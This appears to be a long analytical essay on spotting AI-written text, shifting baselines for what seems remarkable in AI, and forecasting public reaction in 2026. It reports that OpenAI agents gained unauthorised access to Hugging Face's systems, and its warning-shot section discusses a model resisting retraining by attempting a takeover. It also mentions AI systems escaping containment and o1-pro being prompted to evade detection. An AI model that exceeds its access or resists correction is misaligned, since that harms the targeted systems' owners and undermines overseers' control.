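Cues for spotting AI-written text also stop working as models change. One of Russell and colleagues' five frequent users caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles and all of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Then OpenAI released o1-pro, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and the same reader caught only 17% of its articles. This reader treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. Another frequent user, who relied heavily on lists of AI words and had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude test.

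The researchers then tried to fool their readers by compiling the readers' own clues into a guidebook and telling o1-pro to write articles that avoided them. The reader who relied on slang caught none of these articles, and anyone who depends on a single clue is much more vulnerable to the next model. The other four still caught between 87% and 100%, although one also flagged 23% of the human articles. They looked at different things, such as whether quotations sounded natural or details seemed to serve a purpose, which may be why one new model didn't fool them all.

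Daily users of AI may have an advantage in spotting fakes because they keep seeing what current models write. The examples in a lesson stay the same until somebody updates them.

### Doubting what is real

Learning about fakes can also make people doubt real material, as the growing suspicion on the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI suggests. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the general lesson made people worse at recognising real photographs in three of the five generator groups. The specific lesson didn't have this effect. That decline in recognising real photographs explains how accuracy on Stable Diffusion could fall after a lesson, since people were already catching over 90% of its fakes and had little room to improve.

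Geissler and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which tips about AI images made people worse at recognising real ones. Their own lessons did not have this effect, and the feedback in Hashmi and colleagues' experiment left false alarms unchanged. Learning about fakes therefore doesn't always make people doubt real material. Such doubt seems more likely when people learn a long list of possible faults but not which ones apply. A general warning that "images may be AI-made" gives them even less information.

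In 2019, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described a further danger they called the liar's dividend. If people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught by real evidence can dismiss it as fake. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists this among the ways malicious actors could exploit a general loss of trust. An American mayor, Jim Fouts, had already called recordings of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts confirmed they were real.

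In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) used five experiments with 15,287 American adults to test whether such claims work. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a former politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some were then shown a claim, written by the researchers, in which the politician said that the story was false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

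Both versions of the claim increased support for the politician when used against written reports, by 0.17 standard deviations when the claim stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 when it blamed opponents. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw either version. Supporters of the other party also viewed the politician less negatively after seeing the claim.

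The denials mostly failed against video. Schiff and colleagues tested each version twice, and three of the four results were not significant. The exception was blaming opponents, which produced a gain of 0.14 standard deviations in one test. The denials also had no significant effect on trust in the media. Most of the experiments found no effect on belief in the scandal, but when the researchers asked more precisely whether the politician had "really said" the words, 44% of people who saw no denial believed it, compared with 35–36% of those who saw one.

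AI may have little to do with the liar's dividend for written scandals. People have always been able to say that a newspaper made something up, and claiming that a story was misinformation worked at least as well as a simple denial, but not clearly better. It worked better than an apology or silence. In one of the experiments, a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain.

The video results matter more for what happens as people get used to AI, but they are old. Schiff and colleagues ran the first video experiment in February 2021, when 22% of participants had not heard of deepfakes. By the second, in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, that had fallen to 8%. The only denial of a video that worked was in the second experiment. Growing awareness of deepfakes may be the reason, but the researchers also point out that the second experiment took place just after an election, when partisan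 feeling was strong, and used a different pool of participants. If politicians gained little from denying videos because people thought video was hard to fake, they may gain more now. Repeating the experiment would show whether they do.

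## Shifting standards of what counts as remarkable

People's beliefs about what AI can do affect what impresses them. A shifting baseline is a change in what people treat as normal, so that the same event seems less remarkable than before. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly popularized the idea in 1995, arguing that each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and so failed to see how far stocks had already fallen.

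Rising standards can weaken a person's reaction even to something new, whereas habituation requires repeated exposure. Suppose a woman who started using chatbots in 2026 reads some answers that ChatGPT gave in 2022. They will probably seem poor to her, even though she hasn't seen them before. A month away from chatbots wouldn't change that, as it might if she had merely habituated. Only something that exceeds her raised standard will impress her, so a better performance may get the same reaction as a worse one once did, or a weaker one.

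### Weather that people stop mentioning

The best measurements of how standards for the remarkable shift come from research on weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted those about weather in each county and week. Temperatures since the 1980s had changed by different amounts depending on the county and time of year, so the same departure from past temperatures could be new in one place and familiar in another.

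People tweeted more about the weather when a cold season was unusually cold or a hot, humid season was unusually hot. But where the unusual cold had returned for more than five years in a row, it no longer drew extra comment. Unusual heat seemed to lose its effect even faster, though that estimate is less precise. People based their idea of normal on the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

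To check whether people had stopped mentioning the cold because they had found ways to cope with it, such as better coats, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Unusual cold and humid heat made those tweets gloomier, even after five to ten years of exposure. So people apparently stopped remarking on the temperatures but still disliked them. Scoring words as positive or negative is a crude way to measure mood, though, and it could miss some adaptation.

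A baseline that trails a few years behind can hide a slow trend almost completely. Suppose temperatures rise by 0.05 °C a year and people compare each year with the average from two to eight years earlier. That average lags by five years, so every year seems 0.25 °C warmer than normal. The gap will be the same in 2090 as in 2030, although the total warming will be far larger. Ordinary variation between years can easily hide a gap that small.

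Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate in this century under very high emissions. The warming was very large relative to 1981–2010 but only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline, by which about 26% of years felt cooler than normal. Moore and colleagues caution that storms, droughts and wildfires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures. The tweets they studied cover less than three years, so they estimated people's memory by comparing places, not by observing anyone's standards change.

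### The same trend as a yes or a no

When Grace Liu was a student at Princeton, she found that the local lake had not frozen for several winters in a row and that residents missed skating on it. She and her colleagues wondered whether a loss like that makes a slow trend easier to notice. They published their experiments in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) and also describe them in *Informing the Boiling Frog*.

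Researchers showed people one of two graphs about an invented town. One gave its winter temperatures, and the other recorded only whether its lake froze each winter. The two trends were matched to be equally strong. People who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more, and even that its temperature had changed more. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Perceived impact of climate change by NOMIS researchers*, the difference across 799 participants was 0.40 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw the lake record rated the impact higher than about 66% of those who saw the temperatures.

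Part of the reason may be an illusion of sudden change. In another experiment with about 400 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to perceive a sudden shift, and they agreed more about the year it happened. If a lake freezes in nine winters out of ten, then in five, then in one, the change is gradual, but it is tempting to pick one winter as the turning point.

A striking picture can also mislead. *Know Your Stripes* tested climate stripes, which show each year's temperature as a coloured bar. People already greatly overestimated past and future warming, and those seeing stripes for the first time overestimated it even more. The researchers suspect that this effect is temporary and limited to a first viewing.

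### "That's not thinking"

Progress in AI can also be gradual or all-or-nothing. A model's score on a test rises by a few points at a time, while a machine either has or hasn't beaten the world chess champion. An all-or-nothing achievement should be hard to overlook, but people can still decide afterwards that it was the wrong one to watch for.

Observers noticed this habit long ago. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Douglas Hofstadter spread a slightly different version in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979): "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think*, published the same year, described a chorus of critics who said "that's not thinking" each time somebody got a computer to do something new.

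Standards for what counts as remarkable shift partly because people learn. Many people once assumed that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat the best human at chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing but play chess. People were right to conclude that chess was a worse test of intelligence than they had thought. Changing the test becomes an evasion when someone does it every time a machine passes and never changes their mind about the machines.

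In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls the shifting standards for AI a "neverending shell game". He says sceptics twenty years ago would have promised to take notice when AI systems escaped their containment or solved one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI has since done both. To judge progress against a fixed baseline, Aaronson imagines sending the past few weeks' news back twenty years, and concludes that he would have agreed then that it looked like the beginning of an AI singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology.

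That test usefully keeps the baseline fixed, but it assumes that people's earlier judgement was sound, which wasn't always true. Someone in 1977 who heard that a computer would beat the world champion might have expected robot doctors to follow within a year or two.

People now disagree about what counts as a proof. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean community has verified it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, reply that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from, a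 standard the AI proofs do not meet.

The worry behind the new definition long predates the machine's success, although the definition came just afterwards and so looks like a case of moving the goalposts. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised similar doubts about the four-colour theorem, which two mathematicians had proved with a computer three years earlier. A fairer test is whether De Toffoli and Duede would also withhold the word from a proof written by humans that nobody else could follow. If they would, their standard hasn't moved. Either way, their standard concerns understanding, so someone can accept it and still be astonished that a machine settled the question.

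### When steady progress looks flat

Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025), in *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*, put the moving baseline for AI into a formula:

R(t+1) = R(t) + γ(C(t) − R(t))

In Ganuthula and colleagues' model, C is the AI's capability at time t and R is the reference point, the level a user has come to expect. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast expectations catch up; at 0.5, they move halfway towards what the user has just seen. Ganuthula and colleagues argue that steady improvement leads to a slow decline in satisfaction, while a sudden leap brings a short burst of excitement followed by a steeper decline.

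The paper presents no new data, and its curves are hypothetical. Its claims are also not very consistent. In its model, satisfaction grows with the logarithm of capability, but a logarithm keeps rising as long as capability does, so it can't produce a decline. The updating rule doesn't produce a lasting decline either. If capability rises by 10 a year and γ is 0.5, the gap between capability and expectation settles at 20.

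In a simpler model, people compare each year's capability with the average of the previous three years, and their surprise is the difference. Capability rises by 10 a year until it reaches 60 in year 6. After that, it could keep rising at the same rate, jump by an extra 30 in year 7, or slow to 5 a year.

| Year | Steady: capability | Steady: surprise | Jump: capability | Jump: surprise | Slowdown: capability | Slowdown: surprise |
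|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 7 | 70 | 20 | 100 | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| 8 | 80 | 20 | 110 | 40 | 70 | 12 |
| 9 | 90 | 20 | 120 | 30 | 75 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 130 | 20 | 80 | 10 |

When capability rises steadily, people are just as surprised when it reaches 100 as they were when it reached 60. The jump in capability draws a stronger reaction for three years, until people's expectations catch up. The reaction then returns to its old level, although capability remains 30 points above the steady path. During the slowdown, AI still improves every year but impresses people less.

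Whether accelerating progress becomes more surprising depends on how people compare new capabilities with their baseline. If capability doubles every year, its difference from the baseline also doubles, so people who judge by differences should become more and more surprised. People who judge by ratios should be equally surprised each year, because capability is always about 3.4 times the baseline. Nobody seems to know which comparison people use for AI. A shorter memory also makes any trend harder to see, because it keeps the baseline closer to current capability.

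### The autumn of 2026

Mathematicians' standards had begun to shift by August 2026. In a comment on Aaronson's post *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, one reader wrote that a new AI result about the permanent, a quantity that is hard to compute from a table of numbers, would have been "complete science fiction" for an AI a year before but was "far from being a breakthrough". He was judging the result against both what machines can do and what counts as new mathematics, so both statements could be right.

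On 6 October OpenAI released 372 AI-generated mathematics papers, which Aaronson (2026) called *The Mathocalypse*. This was a large jump in capability. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses within days. Roman Sauer, who recognised a favourite trick of his own in two of the solutions, wrote "I am stunned." Tim Santens had thought that one of the results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, was science fiction.

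A month later, such results were routine enough that Aaronson could no longer write about each one. He wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that open problems were "dropping like flies". He made an exception for that conjecture because it bore his name.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson notes that October's partial result already carried most of the implications for number theory. Yet in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Yates compared the full proof that followed to Move 37, a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled expert players. Much of the difference in reaction may be that a partial result only changes a number, while a full proof changes the problem's status from open to solved. The hypothesis was also far more famous than any partial version of it.

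In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote that by 25 November, five days after its announcement, the Riemann proof already felt "like last week's news". He also mentioned a paper posted days earlier by Yupan Liu, who proved with AI's help that two messages are as powerful as any larger number in quantum interactive proofs, where a checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover. As recently as 2025 this would have been one of the field's top results of the year, but Aaronson wrote, "I had to remind myself it had even happened."

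Aaronson had not gone numb, as the post's title suggests. The night before, OpenAI had released a proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) grows as n to the power 9/4. The proof that no method can do better shocked him, because he had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. His reaction resembles the jump in the table, because AI help with a strong theorem had become normal to him, but he was still shocked by a kind of proof he had thought out of reach.

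Anyone might lose track of a paper that appeared in the same week as several larger results, as Liu's did, so forgetting it doesn't require a change in standards. Aaronson's remark that the use of AI "didn't even raise an eyebrow" is better evidence of such a change, since it concerns what seems normal and not what he had time to read. But he is one unusually expressive writer who follows the field closely, so his case can't show how fast other people's standards shifted.

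### Surprise and good forecasting

When Aaronson's nine-year-old son heard about the Riemann proof, he said he wasn't even surprised at this point. Aaronson wondered whether people need to have grown up in "the human math era" to find it surprising. Many adults may also lack the background to be surprised. Mathematicians judge a proof against decades of failed attempts, but someone who has never heard of the hypothesis may think only that computers have always been good at maths. Specialists can also be unimpressed by a theorem, but for different reasons.

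People have good reason to react less to an event they expected. In information theory, an event that someone thought had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so an event given a 5% chance carries 4.3 bits and one given a 50% chance carries 1 bit. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, the odds on a prediction market that someone will settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. If 50% is right, a solution should astonish people much less now than it would have in early November. Mowshowitz thinks the market overreacted, though he also thinks 5% was too low.

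The same applies to the table, where someone who had noticed the trend would predict a capability of 70 in year 7. Because her forecast was good, she would feel no surprise at steady progress, while the person using the three-year average would feel a surprise of 20.

There is little sign that such foresight was common before November. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the projected date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as recently as July and about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters there don't keep their numbers current, but even a generous correction would not bring the date to 2026. In January 2026 the computer scientist Bill Gasarch also expected the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, to take another 10 to 20 years. AI settled it the same year, as Gasarch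 (2026) admits in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*.

Asking people for forecasts is therefore a better way to interpret a lack of surprise than asking how impressed they are. Someone who has updated correctly will predict more results of the same kind, while someone who hasn't noticed the progress will predict few. The forecast also has to be about the right thing. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson reports that his confidence that P ≠ NP barely moved that autumn, from 97% to 95% and then to 96%, but that his estimate of how soon a proof would come did change.

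Expecting an event doesn't make its consequences smaller. Similarly, unusual cold still worsened people's moods after they had stopped tweeting about it. By September Aaronson no longer knew what to tell his graduate students about their careers, and the run of results he later struggled to keep track of gave him no reason to worry less.

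## What fading novelty implies for forecasts of public reaction

People can check a forecast about a theorem against the date of its proof. Forecasts of how the public will react to AI are vaguer, and people tend to make them in the first weeks after a release, when the reaction is strongest, as commentators did when ChatGPT came out. A forecaster who knows that novelty fades might decide to discount such first reactions. The argument for doing so has four premises:

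1. A first reaction to a new capability contains a novelty premium.
2. The premium shrinks at a rate that past cases reveal.
3. The next capability will resemble the past ones.
4. What is left after the premium has gone drives laws, habits and institutions.

If all four premises are true, a forecaster can take the first reaction, subtract the part due to novelty, and predict society's response from what remains. But someone can accept that excitement fades and still reject this conclusion, because any of the other three premises could be false.

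### A worked forecast

The argument amounts to a formula:

reaction = floor + premium × 0.5^(t / half-life)

Suppose attention to a hypothetical product peaks at 100 on release day and eventually settles at a floor of 15. The novelty premium, which is the attention above that floor, starts at 85. With a half-life of 10 days, the premium halves three times by day 30, to about 11, and total attention is about 26.

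| Day | Half-life 10, floor 15 | Half-life 20, floor 15 | Half-life 10, floor 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 58 | 75 | 65 |
| 30 | 26 | 45 | 39 |
| 60 | 16 | 26 | 31 |
| 180 | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Doubling the half-life raises the forecast for day 30 from 26 to 45 but makes no difference by day 180. Doubling the floor doubles the forecast for day 180. Someone planning next month's news coverage therefore needs a good estimate of the half-life, while someone forecasting several years ahead mainly needs a good estimate of the floor.

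The floor is hard to estimate early on. Suppose a forecaster measures attention at 45 on day 30. That fits a half-life of 20 days and a floor of 15 as well as it fits a half-life of 10 days and a floor of 37. The two forecasts for day 180 are then 15 and 37. Daily measurements would help distinguish them, but real data are noisy, and other news repeatedly disrupts the trend.

New releases also interrupt the decline. Suppose the company makes a second release on day 60 and a third on day 120. Each has a premium of 50 and raises the floor by 5, because some of the people it attracts stay. Attention jumps to 71 on day 60 and 76 on day 120. The third launch draws about a quarter less attention than the first, so anyone who compares the launches may conclude that the public is losing interest, even though the floor has risen from 15 to 25.

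### Reactions with nothing to discount

The premise that novelty inflates first reactions holds up well for attention, which fell after almost every release that researchers have tracked. It holds up much less well for alarm, because Americans' concern about AI jumped after ChatGPT's release and has stayed at its new level for three years.

Gallup's survey with Bentley University (Gallup, 2026) is even harder to reconcile with fading fear. Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years, as they would if fear were fading, but became less positive in 2026. Young adults in particular became more sceptical about AI's overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs. A forecaster who fitted a decay curve to the earlier surveys would have expected the improvement to slow, but not to reverse.

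Acceptance and alarm can also rise at the same time. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people worldwide who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The share who say these products make them nervous also rose, to 52%. A forecast therefore can't apply a single discount to public reaction as a whole.

Detection skill doesn't fit the premise of a fading premium either, because most people were not very good at spotting convincing fakes to begin with and had little skill to lose. Suspicion, however, has grown with familiarity, at least on one Reddit forum.

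A defender of the argument could reply that alarm does have a premium, but that new causes of alarm keep replacing the old ones, which would be a rising floor in the formula. This may well be true, but a forecaster who raises the floor whenever alarm fails to fall can explain any result afterwards. The reply is testable only if she says in advance how fast the floor will rise. It is safer to apply the discount only to attention.

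### Few half-lives to borrow

Very few past cases have measured rates of decline that a forecaster could borrow. The estimates for Digg stories, mentions of DALL·E 3 and the appeal of a warm chatbot range from minutes to weeks and concern different reactions to different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Only the Digg estimate is at all firm, and even there the decline had no fixed half-life.

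Forecasts for two years ahead don't need a precise half-life. After six half-lives, less than 2% of the novelty premium is left, so it hardly matters whether the half-life was one week or three. These forecasts do depend on the floor, the level at which reaction settles, and the evidence on floors is no better than the evidence on half-lives. DeepSeek's mentions on Bluesky sank to a low, flat level, while ChatGPT's settled at a much higher one. Both chatbots drew enormous attention, and a forecaster in early 2025 would have had no obvious way to tell from the size of the peak which would have the higher floor.

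### When the next capability does harm

Most of the releases that researchers have studied gave people something to try. The next capability may instead affect people directly, and people tend to react more strongly to intense or unpleasant stimuli before they habituate. Worry about jobs could be an example. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose by seven points in a year, to 27%, while AI was becoming more familiar. The figure covers technology in general, and it measures worry rather than job losses. If many people do lose jobs to AI, they will probably react more as people do to a factory closure than to a new app.

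In July 2026, OpenAI agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. If attention to the breach had followed the formula with a half-life of ten days, at most about 6% of the premium would have been left by 10 September. Yet Congress became more interested that week. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate demands for information from members of both parties. Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called OpenAI leaders' decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. Two days earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with such a warning.

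On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the breach. It wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit meritless but acknowledged that the breach was serious, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The next day Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on "rogue AI", which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend.

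The formula allows new releases to add attention, but it has no term for a later event that changes how people see an earlier one. After Coxon's resignation, a two-month-old security breach became evidence in a debate about whether people can control AI. A forecaster could add such a term, but would then need to predict events like Coxon's resignation.

Senators' reactions may not reflect the public's. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) writes that many people he met during a few weeks away from work had heard of the breach but didn't know what to make of it. That is one man's impression, but it's plausible that the breach made people in Washington more sensitive to new AI capabilities and didn't change how most others react. If so, a forecaster would need separate estimates for the two groups.

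### Laws made at the peak

The premise that the floor drives laws, habits and institutions is fairly sound for habits. People kept using image generators long after they had stopped discussing them. It is weaker for laws, because legislators often act while attention is high, and a law doesn't lapse when people lose interest. The political scientist John Kingdon called these periods of opportunity "policy windows".

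For example, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. When Gallup (2026) asked Americans in July 2026 to name the country's most important problem, only 1% mentioned terrorism. Most of the Patriot Act is still law. Someone who correctly predicted in 2001 that fear of terrorism would fade would have been badly wrong to conclude that the reaction would have little lasting effect.

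The half-life hardly affects a forecast of attention six months ahead, but it may determine whether a law has passed by then. Suppose legislators will act only while attention is above 50. With a floor of 15, they have about 13 days to act if the half-life is 10 days and about 26 if it is 20.

The strongest reply to this objection is that most peaks of attention produce no law, because it takes months to draft a bill and assemble a majority, and attention has usually faded by then. In a discussion of pandemic policy on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor with experience of institutions wrote that activists normally expect a significant reform to take six to ten years, with many failures along the way. If so, the people still working on a problem after the public has moved on have a large influence on what passes, and their number depends on the floor.

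Both processes probably operate together, with high attention getting a subject onto the agenda and people who prepared during the quiet years supplying the text. If so, a forecaster should ask what proposals already exist when attention peaks, which neither the premium nor the floor measures. At the hearing in September, Hawley favoured the old principle that whoever breaks something pays for it, and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said existing laws might already cover some of the harm. By contrast, Liu reports that senators were split over whether slowing AI down would hand China the lead. Liability has centuries of law behind it, so it may have a better chance of being adopted during a short period of high attention than a new system for controlling the pace of AI.

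### Normal technology

The argument about discounting is part of a larger disagreement about whether society will respond to AI well and in time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and people have to reorganise their work around them. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic measures, and that measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

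This might seem to support the discount, since a public that panics at each release would be reacting to the wrong stage, but it doesn't make reactions easy to predict. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that "normal" doesn't mean predictable. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor say hasn't happened, while AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers. The two recommend resilience, the ability to adapt to effects that nobody foresaw, over what they call the false comfort of prediction.

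Their distinction between what AI can do and what it does to society explains a good deal. Lambert wonders what percentage of Americans will care that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics, and he expects most people's daily lives to look much the same in 50 years. But he worries that people who see few benefits will turn against the industry, as Americans turned against nuclear power. The public may therefore not stay calm just because AI's effects are slow. The thesis also does not rule out sudden harm. The Hugging Face breach shows that an AI system can cause a political crisis without first spreading through the economy.

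### No fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had groups of three students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. A student who was alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

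Yudkowsky concludes that the students held back because they were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave the building when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argues that there will be many signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's, but none will work like a fire alarm. People will be able to dispute each sign, and there will be no moment when everyone knows it is acceptable to be frightened.

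He gives two reasons why impressive results won't serve as the alarm. Machines tend to first reach the milestones whose difficulty people most overestimated, so people also learn from each success that the task was easier than they thought. The people who build a technology often can't see it coming either. In 1901, two years before he and his brother achieved powered flight, Wilbur Wright thought it was fifty years away. The shifting baseline adds a third reason, since each sign makes the next one seem more ordinary.

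The closest thing to a test so far came in September 2026, when people inside the leading AI companies warned of extinction and called for a slowdown. If anything short of catastrophe could make alarm socially acceptable, one would expect such warnings to do it. Yet in a YouGov poll later that month, 53% of Democrats said the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The warning signs were still open to dispute, as Yudkowsky predicted.

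But people did act on it. Grace (2021), the main reply to Yudkowsky, argues that people normally act as evidence accumulates, discussion becomes more heated, and a few brave people speak up early and make it easier for others, without waiting for a single event that settles the matter. The autumn of 2026 fits that account well too. The disagreement is about whether action requires near-universal agreement. An alarm that only some people hear could still be useful if a majority in Congress is enough, but it may not be if AI companies in several countries all have to stop at once.

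### Sleepwalk bias

Stefan Schubert, who writes about reasoning and existential risk, argued in 2016 that people who predict disasters often forget that others will try to prevent them, a mistake he called sleepwalk bias. Marx, for instance, expected the ruling classes to do nothing to avert a revolution. The millennium bug, a flaw that could have made computers misread the year 2000, did little damage because programmers spent years fixing it. Schubert thinks people make this mistake partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how others will respond to it, and partly because they confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts.

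Someone who expects nobody to regulate AI because alarm will fade may be making the mistake Schubert describes. People can get used to a danger and still deal with it, as programmers did with the millennium bug long after it had stopped being a novelty. Institutions can also keep responding after the public has lost interest, because they employ people to do so.

Still, Schubert's examples are all disasters that didn't happen. Fishing fleets have destroyed fisheries despite warnings, and governments have known about climate change for decades without stopping it. To show a bias, someone would have to collect a representative sample of predicted disasters and count how many were averted, and nobody has. Schubert claims only that the bias is one reason for less pessimism, and that other reasons may outweigh it.

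If warnings do work, they also make forecasts hard to score. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* explains that a high forecast can lower the risk by prompting people to act, while a low one can raise it by making them complacent. The essay recommends conditional predictions instead. A forecaster could give the chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 if Congress passes a liability law and the chance if it doesn't. Only the forecast whose condition is met can be scored, but neither is wrong merely because people heeded a warning.

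### Waiting for a warning shot

Some writers expect a warning shot, a limited disaster or near-disaster that frightens people into action. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* defines one as a public display of misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers didn't intend) that doesn't threaten humanity's existence. Early writers on AI safety thought this unlikely because they expected an AI clever enough to be dangerous to hide its intentions until it could win.

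The essay gives reasons to think warning shots have become more likely. Companies replace their models often, so a model that expects to lose its goals in retraining might make a clumsy attempt to take control while it still can. Models' abilities are also uneven, so one that is brilliant at hacking might badly misjudge the other things it would need to take control. Slow progress would also allow more time for such failures. A failure that everyone can see would spare politicians from regulating something that hasn't happened yet, which governments are notoriously bad at.

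Nate Soares (2022) disagrees in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, citing COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions and cost trillions of dollars. In early 2021 he urged people to use it to get better policy on biological risks, as practice for AI. Afterwards governments still funded research that makes viruses more dangerous, although in his view only a handful of scientists who found it interesting were pushing for it. AI has an enormous industry behind it, so he sees little reason to expect governments to respond sensibly to AI when they failed on an easier problem.

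Readers replied that one failure is a small sample. Governments reacted strongly to the 2001 attacks, prepared for the millennium bug, and helped the former Soviet republics secure their nuclear weapons. One reader suggested that the response might depend on factors including whether the danger threatens the decision-makers personally, how sudden the harm is, and whether there is already a plan for responding. Another recalled that pandemic policy in Britain had seemed easy to influence. Soares's defenders answered that AI would require a better response than any government has managed, so ordinary successes are not very reassuring.

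People can also disagree about whether an event was a warning shot at all. A comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who was discussing the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023: "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Since by definition the worst didn't happen, what one person considers a warning shot another may consider a minor bug.

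The Hugging Face breach closely matches the definition, as two readers of *Preparing for a Warning Shot* pointed out in its comments. It led to hearings and a lawsuit, which is more than Soares's pessimism would suggest, but by the end of September it had not led to a new law. Its wider political effect came only after insiders' warnings had given people a way to interpret it. This supports Gwern's point and the essay's advice to decide in advance what a given incident would show and how to respond. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* notes that Dario Amodei once said he would support much stronger regulation if there were stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. In September 2026 he called for slowing down. Anyone who had asked him beforehand what evidence he meant could now check whether he had kept to it.

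An alarming display of what AI can do could push governments in a helpful direction, but it could equally persuade them that they need more AI before their rivals get it. Soares and the writers who hope for a warning shot both assume that any reaction would be helpful.

### Writing a question that can be scored

The forecast "The public will have got used to AI by 2028" can't be scored because it doesn't specify what would make it false. A question that can be scored needs one reaction, one measure, one date and a rule for awkward cases. *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, is a good model. It resolved to the average share of people who named the advancement of computers or technology as the country's most important problem in the latest four monthly Gallup polls at the end of 2025. Its rules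 also covered what would happen if Gallup added a separate category for AI.

Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* does the same for opinion. It takes the last YouGov poll of 2026 on the subject and subtracts the share who think AI's drawbacks greatly or somewhat outweigh its benefits from the share who think the reverse. If 35% say benefits and 50% say drawbacks, the result is −15. The rules list which wordings count, which matters because answers about AI have varied so much with wording. At one point, bettors gave a negative result about an 86% chance.

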